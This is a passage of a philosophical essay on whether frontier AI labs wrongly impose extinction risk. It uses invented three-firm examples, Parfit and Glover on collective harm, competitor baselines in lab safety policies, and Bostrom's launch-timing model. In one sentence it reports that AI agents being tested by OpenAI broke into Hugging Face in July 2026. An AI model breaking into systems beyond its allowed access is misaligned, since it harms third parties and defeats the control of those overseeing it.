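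Both judgments about A can be correct because they use different baselines. Its managers can't undo its opening, so when they decide whether to close, they should compare the 10% risk if A continues with the 11% risk if it closes. Continuing may be the better choice for Ana. But when Ana asks what A has done to her, the comparison is with the 6% risk if A had never opened, so A has imposed four percentage points of risk on her. A good reason to continue doesn't answer that complaint. She might agree that A should continue and still hold that it owes her something for those four points, just as you might be glad that the man knocked the glass away and still want an apology.

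### What A would have to show

To answer Ana's complaint, A has to show that she would be at least as badly off if it had never opened. If A can't be sure of this, it can work out how confident it would need to be. Suppose A either had no influence on B and C, in which case Ana's risk without it would be 11%, or spurred them on as in the changed story, in which case her risk would be 6%. If the two are equally likely, her expected risk without A is 8.5%. Her actual risk is 10%, so A has added 1.5 percentage points. A breaks even when the chance that it had no influence is 80%, since 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10. If the chance is lower than that, A has imposed a risk on her by its own figures, even if it is probably harmless.

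The 80% figure depends on the invented numbers, but it is high for a reason that would apply more widely. A lowered Ana's risk by one point if it had no influence on the race, and raised it by four if it did. A firm that makes a race slightly safer, but may have done much to start or speed it up, needs to be very confident that it did not do so before it can claim to have lowered the risk.

A would also have to be careful about what it counts as its work. Suppose A's training runs add one point to Ana's risk, while tools it publishes for finding flaws in other firms' models remove two. Ana is then a point better off than if A had done nothing, so a literal reading of the worse than nothing account would mean that even the training runs don't harm her. But if A could have published the tools without the training runs, doing so would have left her two points better off. The standard account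 gives a more sensible answer here because it removes only the training runs and leaves the tools in place. A's defence holds for the training only if the tools, or some other protection, depend on it.

Even if Ana faces a lower risk than she would without A, A may not have chosen well among its options. The agent who presses 99 does better than if she did nothing, but Norcross still considers her choice very bad, because button 0 was just as easy to press. Carlson shows that the standard account can mislead people about which of two options to prefer. In his example, you can throw a dart at one of two boards. The first pays $1,000, but a thin ring around it pays $1,200. The second pays $100, and missing it pays nothing. If you hit the first board, the closest alternative is hitting the ring, so you count as having harmed yourself. If you hit the second, the closest alternative is a miss,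 so you count as having benefited yourself. You still have no reason to aim at the second board. Similarly, if A can choose between a cautious plan and a fast one, what matters to Ana is how her risk under one compares with her risk under the other, not whether the fast plan is safer than whatever A would have done in its place.

The 6% is the hardest of these figures to establish. A can watch what B and C do now, and it might learn what closing would do by seeing where engineers go when they leave. But it can't observe what B and C would have done if A had never existed. The best evidence would be about how B and C began, such as what their founders and investors were planning before A published anything, and which methods they took from A. B and C know more about this than A does, but they have little reason to admit that they would have been slower without it.

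## "If we stop, someone else will build it": the baseline when several labs act

B and C can also compare Ana's risk with what it would be if one firm closed. Suppose that if B alone closed, some of its engineers would join the careful A and the rest would join C, and that the good and bad effects would cancel out, leaving Ana's risk at 10%. Suppose that C's closing alone would also leave her risk at 10%.

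| Who closes | Ana's 20-year risk | Change for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | none |
| Only A | 11% | 1 point worse |
| Only B | 10% | none |
| Only C | 10% | none |
| All three | 2% | 8 points better |

A's managers can correctly tell Ana that closing their firm alone would make her less safe, and the managers of B and C can correctly tell her that closing either of theirs alone would not help. Yet she would be eight points safer if all three closed. Each firm takes the other two as given, so none of them counts those eight points.

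### Two gunmen

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a two-person version of the problem. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If X had not fired, the man would have died anyway, and the same is true of Y, so neither gunman made a difference to whether he died.

Perry would say that each gunman harmed the victim, since he thinks a man who burns down a house harms its owner even if another fire was about to reach it. Parfit keeps the counterfactual test. He argues that, in the sense that matters for deciding what to do, an act harms people only if they would have suffered less harm without it, so neither X nor Y harms the man. But he doesn't think this clears them of wrongdoing, because he holds that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

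Under this principle, Ana can accept every figure the firms give her, including A's forecast about B and C, and still object that the three together added eight points to her risk and that each does wrong by taking part. The baseline is still counterfactual, but it is now a world without any of the three firms.

The principle needs a rule about who belongs to the group. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. Parfit's rule is that the group is the *smallest* set of people such that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have suffered the harm.

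A careful firm might use this rule in its own defence. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him, so X alone makes up the group that harmed him. Firm A might say that it is like Y, because B and C created the danger and A works on AGI only because they do.

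Whether that is true depends on what A would do if B and C stopped. If A would stop as well, Ana's risk would fall to 2%. B and C would then be the smallest group, and A would have a good case for being left out of it. If A would carry on alone at a calmer pace, Ana's risk would fall only to 5%. B and C would then account for five of the eight points, and the other three would remain until A stopped too.

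A can show whether it races only because its rivals do by promising to stop if they stop. Parfit discusses agreements in which each person promises to act well on condition that all the others promise the same. Such a promise does not bind anyone until everyone has joined. Parfit thinks large groups will rarely reach these agreements because unanimity is hard to get, but there are only three firms here. If A says it races only because its rivals do but refuses to make the promise, Ana has a reason to doubt it.

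Parfit's rule works less well when there are more participants than the harm requires. He imagines that four people can raise a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and that five people stand on it. No one person's presence makes a difference, and there is no single smallest group to credit with the rescue, since any two of the five could have prevented it by staying away. Likewise, if two firms are enough for a dangerous race, any two of A, B and C could end it by stopping, and the rule does not settle which two are responsible.

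Parfit rejects equal shares as a guide to action. Suppose four people would save the hundred miners without you, and you could save ten other people by yourself. If you join the four, your equal share is twenty lives, which is more than ten, but the ten die and no more miners are saved. Similarly, dividing the eight points equally assigns each firm about 2.7, but A would be wrong to conclude that closing would lower Ana's risk by that much. On the figures above, closing would raise it by one point. Equal shares might still be a fair way to divide a bill for compensation.

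### A bean from every plate

Parfit borrowed some of his cases from Jonathan Glover, whose 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* is about this excuse. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover considers a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. You think it would be better if nobody did this work, but if you turn the job down, someone else will take it. Glover defends the view that only consequences matter here, so taking the job is not wrong if it really makes no difference. But he argues that people who say it makes no difference are usually mistaken about the facts.

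One mistake Glover describes is about size. A donation that won't end a famine may still save somebody's life, but it is easy to conclude that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. Another is about harms too small to notice. A hundred hungry bandits raid a village of a hundred tribesmen, and each bandit eats one tribesman's lunch. The next week they have qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and the pleasure of eating one bean is too small for anyone to detect, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The tribesmen are as hungry as they were the week before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

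Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the whole harm, not as zero. Each bandit took a hundred beans, the equivalent of one man's lunch, and it doesn't matter how many plates they came from.

AI risk is easy to spread in the same way. If a training run added a tenth of a percentage point to everyone's chance of dying, Ana could not notice the difference, but the expected toll across eight billion people would be eight million deaths. Häggström calculates that a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He takes that figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because decision theorists still dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

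The bean example doesn't settle the case of the weapons laboratory, though. If one bandit had stayed at home, every tribesman would have had one more bean. But if B closes, A and C take over its work, so Ana's risk stays the same however large B's own contribution looks. Glover's principle answers a firm that says its contribution is small, but not one that says somebody else would make the same contribution.

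For that, he has to look for further effects, some of which he calls spirals. When a political party keeps losing, a vote for it looks wasted, so it loses more support. Voting for it may help stop the decline even if it is bound to lose. Similarly, if B closed and its founders said publicly that the work was too dangerous, some investors might leave the field, or a government might begin to take the danger seriously. Or investors might just move their money to C. Nobody can know in advance whether such effects would raise or lower the risk, but a firm that reports its own effect as exactly zero has left them out.

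Many people would answer B by asking "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't find this persuasive, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. Ana would not want everyone to do "that" if it means building AGI, but she might be happy for everyone to do it if it means building AGI more carefully than one's rivals, so every lab can pick the description that suits it.

Glover ends by worrying that people who believe harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference would talk themselves into all sorts of bad behaviour on false premises. He considers whether the principle should be known only to a few. It is too late for that in the AI industry, because the labs use the excuse in public.

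### A group that nobody runs

There is a serious objection to comparing Ana's 10% with the 2% she would face if all three firms closed. A's board can close A, but not B or C, and the three firms make no decisions as a group. Nobody can choose to close all three, so it seems unfair to blame people for not doing so.

Parfit came to share part of this view. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough, unfinished draft, he withdraws the appeal to groups that he had made four years earlier and says that "the mistake was mine". He argues that what we call a group's decision is just individual decisions combined by some rule. A theory of what to do therefore only has to tell each person what to do, given what that person has reason to believe about the others.

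He does not conclude that a person who makes no difference may do as he likes. He pictures possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Sometimes people who have all chosen badly are in a *flat valley*, where one person changing course makes things neither better nor worse. Sometimes they are on a *lower peak*, where one person changing course makes things worse, although everyone would be better off if they all moved together to a higher peak.

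B and C are in a flat valley. If B closes alone, Ana loses nothing, and if the others close too, she gains a great deal. Parfit says that people here ought to aim for the better outcome if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do so, because trying cannot hurt. So B's reason to carry on, at least as far as Ana's safety is concerned, is weakest when its excuse is literally true. B would lose its profits, but it can hardly offer her that as a reason to bear the risk.

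If A closes alone, Ana's risk rises from 10% to 11%, although it would fall to 2% if all three labs closed. But A doesn't know that it would be alone. If B and C are about to close anyway, A's closing lowers her risk from 5% to 2%. Closing therefore lowers her expected risk if the chance that B and C are about to close is more than one in four. The threshold is lower if B and C would never stop of their own accord but might follow A. Ana's risk is then 2% if A closes and they follow, 11% if A closes and they don't, and 10% if A carries on, so closing lowers her expected risk if the chance that they follow is more than one in nine.

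These numbers come from the invented example, and a manager at A might reasonably think the real chance of being followed is well below one in nine. But A could raise that chance by publishing its evidence of danger, calling for a law that binds all three firms, or offering the conditional promise to stop. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that someone who does the best he can on his own may still fail to do what he ought. He should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and whether he could persuade it. This requirement falls on each firm individually, so it applies even though the firms have no common boardroom.

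Parfit's later view does change what Ana can say about blame. In the draft he holds that two gunmen can act wrongly together even when neither does individually, in the sense of "wrong" that ignores what they knew and intended. Blame, however, belongs only to individuals and depends on what each could foresee. It is not divided among them, so two murderers don't each deserve half the blame a lone murderer would. If the gunmen had agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire.

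None of this lowers Ana's risk. It is eight points higher than if all the firms had stopped, whether or not anyone can fairly be blamed for the whole eight. A government could also close all three firms at once if they are all within its reach, and the 2% is the expected result of doing so. The objection that nobody has this choice therefore fails for such a government.

### How each lab became the next one's reason

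In the example, A, B and C simply happen to work at the same time, but the real labs are more closely connected. According to Häggström, who draws on *The Compendium* (2024) by Connor Leahy and colleagues, DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind. In his account, Anthropic, and later xAI, came about because their founders distrusted OpenAI.

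The founders of each new lab could truthfully say that somebody else was already building AGI. OpenAI's founders could point to one such lab, Anthropic's to two and xAI's to three. As the field grew, each additional lab may well have made less difference to the risk. But by acting on this excuse, each group of founders made it truer for the next and gave them another reason to begin.

By Parfit's test, a person is also responsible for effects that come about through other people's choices. If OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, OpenAI's contribution to the risk is also a consequence of founding DeepMind. But a founder's distrust of a rival doesn't prove that he would have done nothing without that distrust. Several of these people were interested in AGI before they had anyone to distrust, and the money to build large models might have come anyway.

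Häggström thinks that several motives drive the race, including commercial pressure and confidence that one's own company can handle the danger. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström insists that explaining the labs' conduct does not excuse it. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

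Anthropic states the argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but if powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to others.

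"Regardless" can mean two things. Powerful AI may be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, which is plausible and corresponds to the table row where only A closes. Or it may be coming regardless of what all the labs do, a much stronger claim that would make the row where all three close irrelevant. The bet depends only on the weaker claim. Anthropic also seems to think the joint alternative would be better. *Session 19*, an online collection of responses to the constitution, quotes the company as saying that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be approaching the development of advanced AI quite differently.

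The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about the risk of AI taking power from people. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI destroys the whole future of the human species at 10% or more, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause that outcome. He holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company now pursuing superintelligence do so with current knowledge.

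In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify the present danger. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because they too would gain from a delay of at least a few years, during which researchers could learn how to make it safe. He concludes that "the only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it. He adds that it is easy to give a bad justification of this form, such as that others will build it anyway and one would like to be part of the action.

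For Carlsmith, the case for a frontier lab depends almost entirely on the baseline. A firm cannot justify its work compared with a world where nobody builds superintelligence, but it may be able to compared with a world where its rivals go on without it. He uses the first comparison to decide what the law should be, and the second to decide whether Anthropic should close and whether he should work there.

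He also considers whether to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma and follow the policy one wants every participant to follow. He thinks this would be a good argument for Anthropic to stop if the other participants reasoned similarly, so that Anthropic's choice was in effect a choice for all of them. But some of them apparently intend to continue whatever anyone else does. Suppose C is such a firm. Then A and B can bring about a world in which only C is at work, but only someone with the power to stop C can bring about the one in which Ana's risk is 2%. This is a reason for A to support regulation, as Carlsmith does. It is also a reason to check carefully whether C really would continue regardless, since every firm in a race has an interest in describing its rivals that way.

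Carlsmith feels worse about today's AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, and his first view is that the company does more good than harm. But he notes that the comparison also has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Many of them care about safety and might have worked at other labs, in government or for non-profits. That changes the 11% in the table, which assumed that A's engineers would take their skills to less careful firms. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race on its own to do the right thing, and he is not confident that it would.

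A commenter wrote that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". But someone can consistently think that the law should forbid a trade and that, while the trade is legal, it is better to have scrupulous people in it. Whether Carlsmith is right about the second point depends on how much good such people can do from inside, and on whether somebody else would build it.

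### Would someone else build it?

One way to test this claim is to measure how far other developers trail the leading labs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If that is roughly right, other developers would soon match a leading lab's current abilities even if it stopped.

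Those abilities might have taken longer than three months to appear if the leading labs had never existed. Developers who follow can see which methods work, hire people who have used them, and train their own models on the leaders' output. A cyclist riding close behind another may be only a second back but much slower riding alone. The lag is therefore some evidence of what would happen if one lab stopped now, but very little evidence of what would have happened if all of them had stopped, or if none had opened.

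The pauses of 2026 come closer to an experiment. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Meanwhile, its rival xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Late in September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again, and on 30 September Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

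These releases show that rivals kept working, but not that anyone filled a gap, because companies prepare a model for months and the first pause lasted only weeks. Detecting substitution would require knowing whether customers, engineers or investors left OpenAI while it paused, and whether its rivals sped up as a result. Anthropic, which had had incidents of its own, reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Two leading labs therefore held back some of their work in the same summer, each for its own reasons. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed that it needed to slow down. Joint restraint is therefore at least possible, though both pauses were partial and voluntary.

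### When a rival's risk becomes the yardstick

Labs have also written the competitor baseline into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

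Anthropic reasoned similarly in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, because the additional risk due to Anthropic would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith had written three months earlier that companies' freedom to revise such policies limits how far they can be relied on, especially as competition grows.

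These policies use *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what competitors' systems already pose. The measure has some merit. If instructions for making a weapon are already on a public website, a model that repeats them adds little danger, and refusing to repeat them does little good. But marginal risk has the same weakness as the one-firm test, because it takes the rivals' conduct as given, and the rivals may use the same measure.

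Risk can compound when each firm compares its new system with the riskiest one already on the market. Suppose that system poses a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Firms A, B and C take turns releasing a new one, and each accepts a risk up to a tenth higher than that of the riskiest existing system. If every release goes to that limit, the first brings the risk to 0.55% and the second to 0.605%. After 24 releases, eight from each firm, the risk is 0.5% × 1.1²⁴, or about 4.9%, nearly ten times what it was at the start. Every firm kept to its rule, and no single release added even half a percentage point. If they had all compared with the original 0.5%, none could have gone above 0.55%.

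OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stricter than its rival's gives some protection against this, since a firm that keeps to it won't have the weakest safeguards. But OpenAI can still relax its standards to just above those of the worst competitor, and it decides for itself what counts as a "meaningful" increase. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, has stricter rules for comparing models. A developer may test a model less fully if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. But the reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A rival's untested new release does not qualify, so it cannot loosen the standard for other developers.

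A marginal-risk rule also depends on an honest forecast of what others will do, and the firm making the forecast benefits if it is pessimistic. The effects of a similar incentive have been measured in forest conservation, where some projects sell carbon credits for protecting forests from clearing. The number of credits depends on a baseline, which is the developers' advance forecast of deforestation without the project. The more deforestation they forecast, the more credits they can sell.

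Thales West and colleagues tested these forecasts in a 2023 study in *Science*. They compared 26 projects in six countries with similar areas of forest that no project protected. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and only about 6% of the credits they had expected to generate corresponded to real reductions. The developers need not have lied. Many had assumed that past deforestation rates would continue, so where clearing later slowed for other reasons, such as a change in government policy, the slowdown was counted as the project's reduction.

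Firm A is in the same position when it tells Ana that B and C would have made things worse. It is forecasting what others would do, and the worse the forecast, the more risk it is allowed to take. A's managers may believe their forecast, as the forest developers may have believed theirs. But West and colleagues could compare a forest with other forests. There is no similar comparison for Firm A's forecast, so if it is inflated, people may never find out.

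## The status quo baseline and the deaths AGI might prevent

Ana could avoid the dispute over what A's rivals would have done by measuring from how things stand now, which anyone can observe. But this baseline can be read as the current state held fixed or as the current course continued, and the two readings give opposite answers in the three-firm example.

### A state or a course

The status quo can mean a fixed state in which nobody goes any further. In the example, all three firms stop and Ana's risk is 2%. Building raises it to 10%, an increase of eight percentage points. The status quo can also mean the current course, in which the three firms carry on as they do now. Ana's risk is then already 10%, so building adds nothing, and a government that closed all three firms would benefit her by cutting her risk by eight points.

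| Meaning of "status quo" | Ana's risk under it | Effect of building | Effect of closing all three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state held fixed | 2% | adds 8 points | none |
| Present course continued | 10% | none | removes 8 points |

The status quo can mean the current course of events, in which AI development continues, or the current state of the world, in which AGI does not exist. People who call a moratorium on AI a drastic intervention are usually comparing it with the current course, while people who call AGI an experiment on humanity are usually comparing it with the current state, and neither group is misusing the words.

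Suppose a factory has poured waste into a river every day for ten years. If the baseline is the course already under way, the owner changes nothing by pouring in more tomorrow, and the fishermen downstream who take him to court are the ones changing things. Hardly anyone would accept that. If a continued course settled who imposes risk on whom, any harm would stop being an imposition once it had gone on long enough. This is a good reason not to judge the firms by the course reading, though a forecaster still needs it to predict what Ana will face.

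The fixed state has a different problem, because nobody can hold everything fixed. A government could perhaps freeze the abilities of AI systems, but it can't stop Ana from ageing. If she is 40 now, in twenty years she will be 60 and have some of the illnesses common at that age. So even a baseline that keeps AI's abilities fixed includes a course of events in which people grow old and die.

### The reversal test

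Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that people often prefer the present state of things to another because of status quo bias. They define this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One study they cite asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose their own service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Unless the two groups' tastes happened to match the service they were getting, many customers must have preferred their service partly because they already had it.

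People's choices also depend on which starting point they have in mind. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Bostrom and Ord also describe, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of people chose the certain rescue. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% of them took the gamble. The two pairs of options are identical, but the first is described relative to a state where everyone dies and the second relative to one where nobody does. A writer on AGI can likewise describe a cure that nobody develops either as a gain people miss or as lives they lose.

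Bostrom and Ord propose detecting the bias by considering the opposite change. They were writing about medically safe ways to raise human intelligence, which many people thought would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks that neither raising nor lowering intelligence would do good seems to believe that the present level is about the best there is, and should give a reason for thinking so. If only a few of a quantity's many possible values are best, it would be a coincidence for the actual value to be one of them. An entry called *reversal test* on the forum LessWrong applies this to lifespan. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think that people now live for just the right length of time.

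A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) distinguishes two tests. In the second, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe therapy would offset it. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison fades, leaving them cleverer than they were at the start. If they would not then want to undo the therapy, they have some reason to want it even without the poison.

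Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can survive these questions. One way is to show that the move to a new level is costly or dangerous, even if the new level is better. For AGI, this is the main reply. A passenger can object to her taxi jumping the bridge without thinking that her side of the canal is the best place in the city. Ana can likewise believe that a world with safe superintelligence would be far better than today's and still object to eight points of risk on the way there. The reversal test counts only against people who think today's level of AI is ideal, and many critics of the labs would be glad to go back to a lower one.

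The second test has a similar weakness. Suppose a new disease would cut people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 20, and a risky superintelligence would restore it. Ana might accept the risk and keep the extra 20 years if the disease later vanished, but refuse the same risk in a world without the disease. She is not necessarily biased, because going from 20 years to 40 may matter more to her than going from 40 to 60, and once the danger has passed, she can keep the gain without taking any further risk.

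The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and defended a bias towards valuable things that already exist. A person can sensibly refuse to destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Somebody who values humanity in this way may refuse to risk it for something better. But the man with the fatal illness also exists and is valuable, and leaving AI as it is does nothing to conserve him.

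### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper starts from the about 170,000 people who die every day from disease, ageing and other misfortunes. Critics of the labs had likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which nobody needs to play to stay alive. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health.

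The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people alive now. It also leaves out possibilities that most people would find outlandish, such as that we live in a simulation. Its simplest calculation compares how long people would live with and without superintelligence. Without it, an average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

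Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that 1 − x must exceed 40/1,400, or about 3%. So x must be below 97%. If superintelligence did much less for medicine and left people with 60 years instead of 40, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

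The same formula applies to Ana. If developing superintelligence carried an 8% risk of immediate death, she would break even if success gave her 40/0.92, or about 43.5, more years of life. That is about three and a half years more than she would otherwise expect.

All this assumes that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately, though by this arithmetic the bet is fair. His more elaborate versions allow for this reluctance, and for people who care less about the distant future. If Ana values each year 3% less than the one before, her 40 years are worth about 18 of today's years and 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the simple limit falls from 97% to 44%.

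### The Faust parameter

Even 44% is far above Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%, which he describes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* as the most risk he might accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He separately estimates a chance of about 2% that the AI race will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks it at least as likely that the race will play a central part in saving humanity, and he favours going ahead with extreme caution.

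In Bostrom's formula, someone who cares only about years of life and accepts a risk of at most 2% must expect very little from success. She breaks even if it extends her remaining life from 40 years to 40/0.98, or 40.8, a gain of about ten months. Aaronson was stating the risk he would take for answers rather than years, and he might accept more for years. Still, disagreement about medicine can hardly explain the gap between 2% and 97%. People with a low limit probably care about more than their own lifespan. They may care whether anyone comes after them, or whether their children die too, and if so the formula leaves out what they most want to protect.

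### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. Researchers could use a delay to make superintelligence safer, while people went on dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this by letting the danger shrink by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if the fall in risk saves more expected life than the year's deaths cost. From the formula in his appendix, launching becomes the better choice once the risk has fallen to

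(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the yearly risk after it (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. The table applies the formula to several values of r.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
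| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting adds little safety, so in the first row it is best to launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everybody. Fast progress also keeps the wait short, because researchers soon finish the safety work. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years.

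The model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which yields the right average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people, because people mostly die old and most of those alive are not old yet. If the risk from AGI falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8% instead of 2.5% makes waiting another year worthwhile as long as the risk is above roughly 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so this advantage of waiting would shrink.

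In later versions of the model, Bostrom divides the wait into two parts, before and after developers can build AGI. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing at it. The best plan in many of his scenarios is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A medical breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer pause, since fewer people would die during it. The pause should be shorter if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

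He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving, so that AI jumped ahead once the pause ended. A short moratorium might become permanent. He is less worried about a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody controls the timing in the way they assume.

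### Eight billion patients

A patient with heart disease decides for herself whether to have the operation. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. Whatever form of consent one requires, the surgery comparison leaves it out, and consent is what makes a dangerous operation permissible. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if he is right about the odds.

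Bostrom does not claim to show who may decide. But one can't simply add consent to his argument, because the people affected would disagree about when to launch. Suppose again that safety work shrinks the danger by 10% a year. By his formula, someone with a life expectancy of two years should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 82%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below 13%. They can agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates, but one date has to apply to both.

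Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour one. He adds that an old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but that the young also have parents they want to save, so such concerns might roughly cancel out. Here he reasons as a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. A commenter on the paper objected to this approach because it gives the patient's own preferences no place.

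Häggström doubts that many real people have the preferences in the model. He thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would find the question absurd rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, and one of his readers replied that he would accept 1% without hesitation and think seriously about 20%. We could survey people to find out what they prefer. Häggström argues that overriding their answers on the grounds that they are confused about what they want would be paternalism, and that he can't favour paternalism that seeks long lives for people at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

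Other commenters questioned the list of outcomes. The simple model includes only death, ordinary life and a very long life, but an AI controlled by a few powerful people might also leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which some would think worse than death. People might also find treatments for ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom shows how the best launch date would change if death rates fell before launch, but one commenter pointed out that he does not estimate how likely this is. The chance of a treatment matters most to the young, who have decades in which one might arrive.

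### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A LessWrong commenter based an objection on this reading. Suppose somebody could extend the lives of 3% of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97% now. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal is an improvement in the simple model, though most people would find it monstrous.

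The commenter argued that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations. The 3% who survive the monstrous deal can have children and carry on with whatever people value, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving no survivors. So a person who rejects the killing but accepts the gamble can't be motivated by concern for humanity's future.

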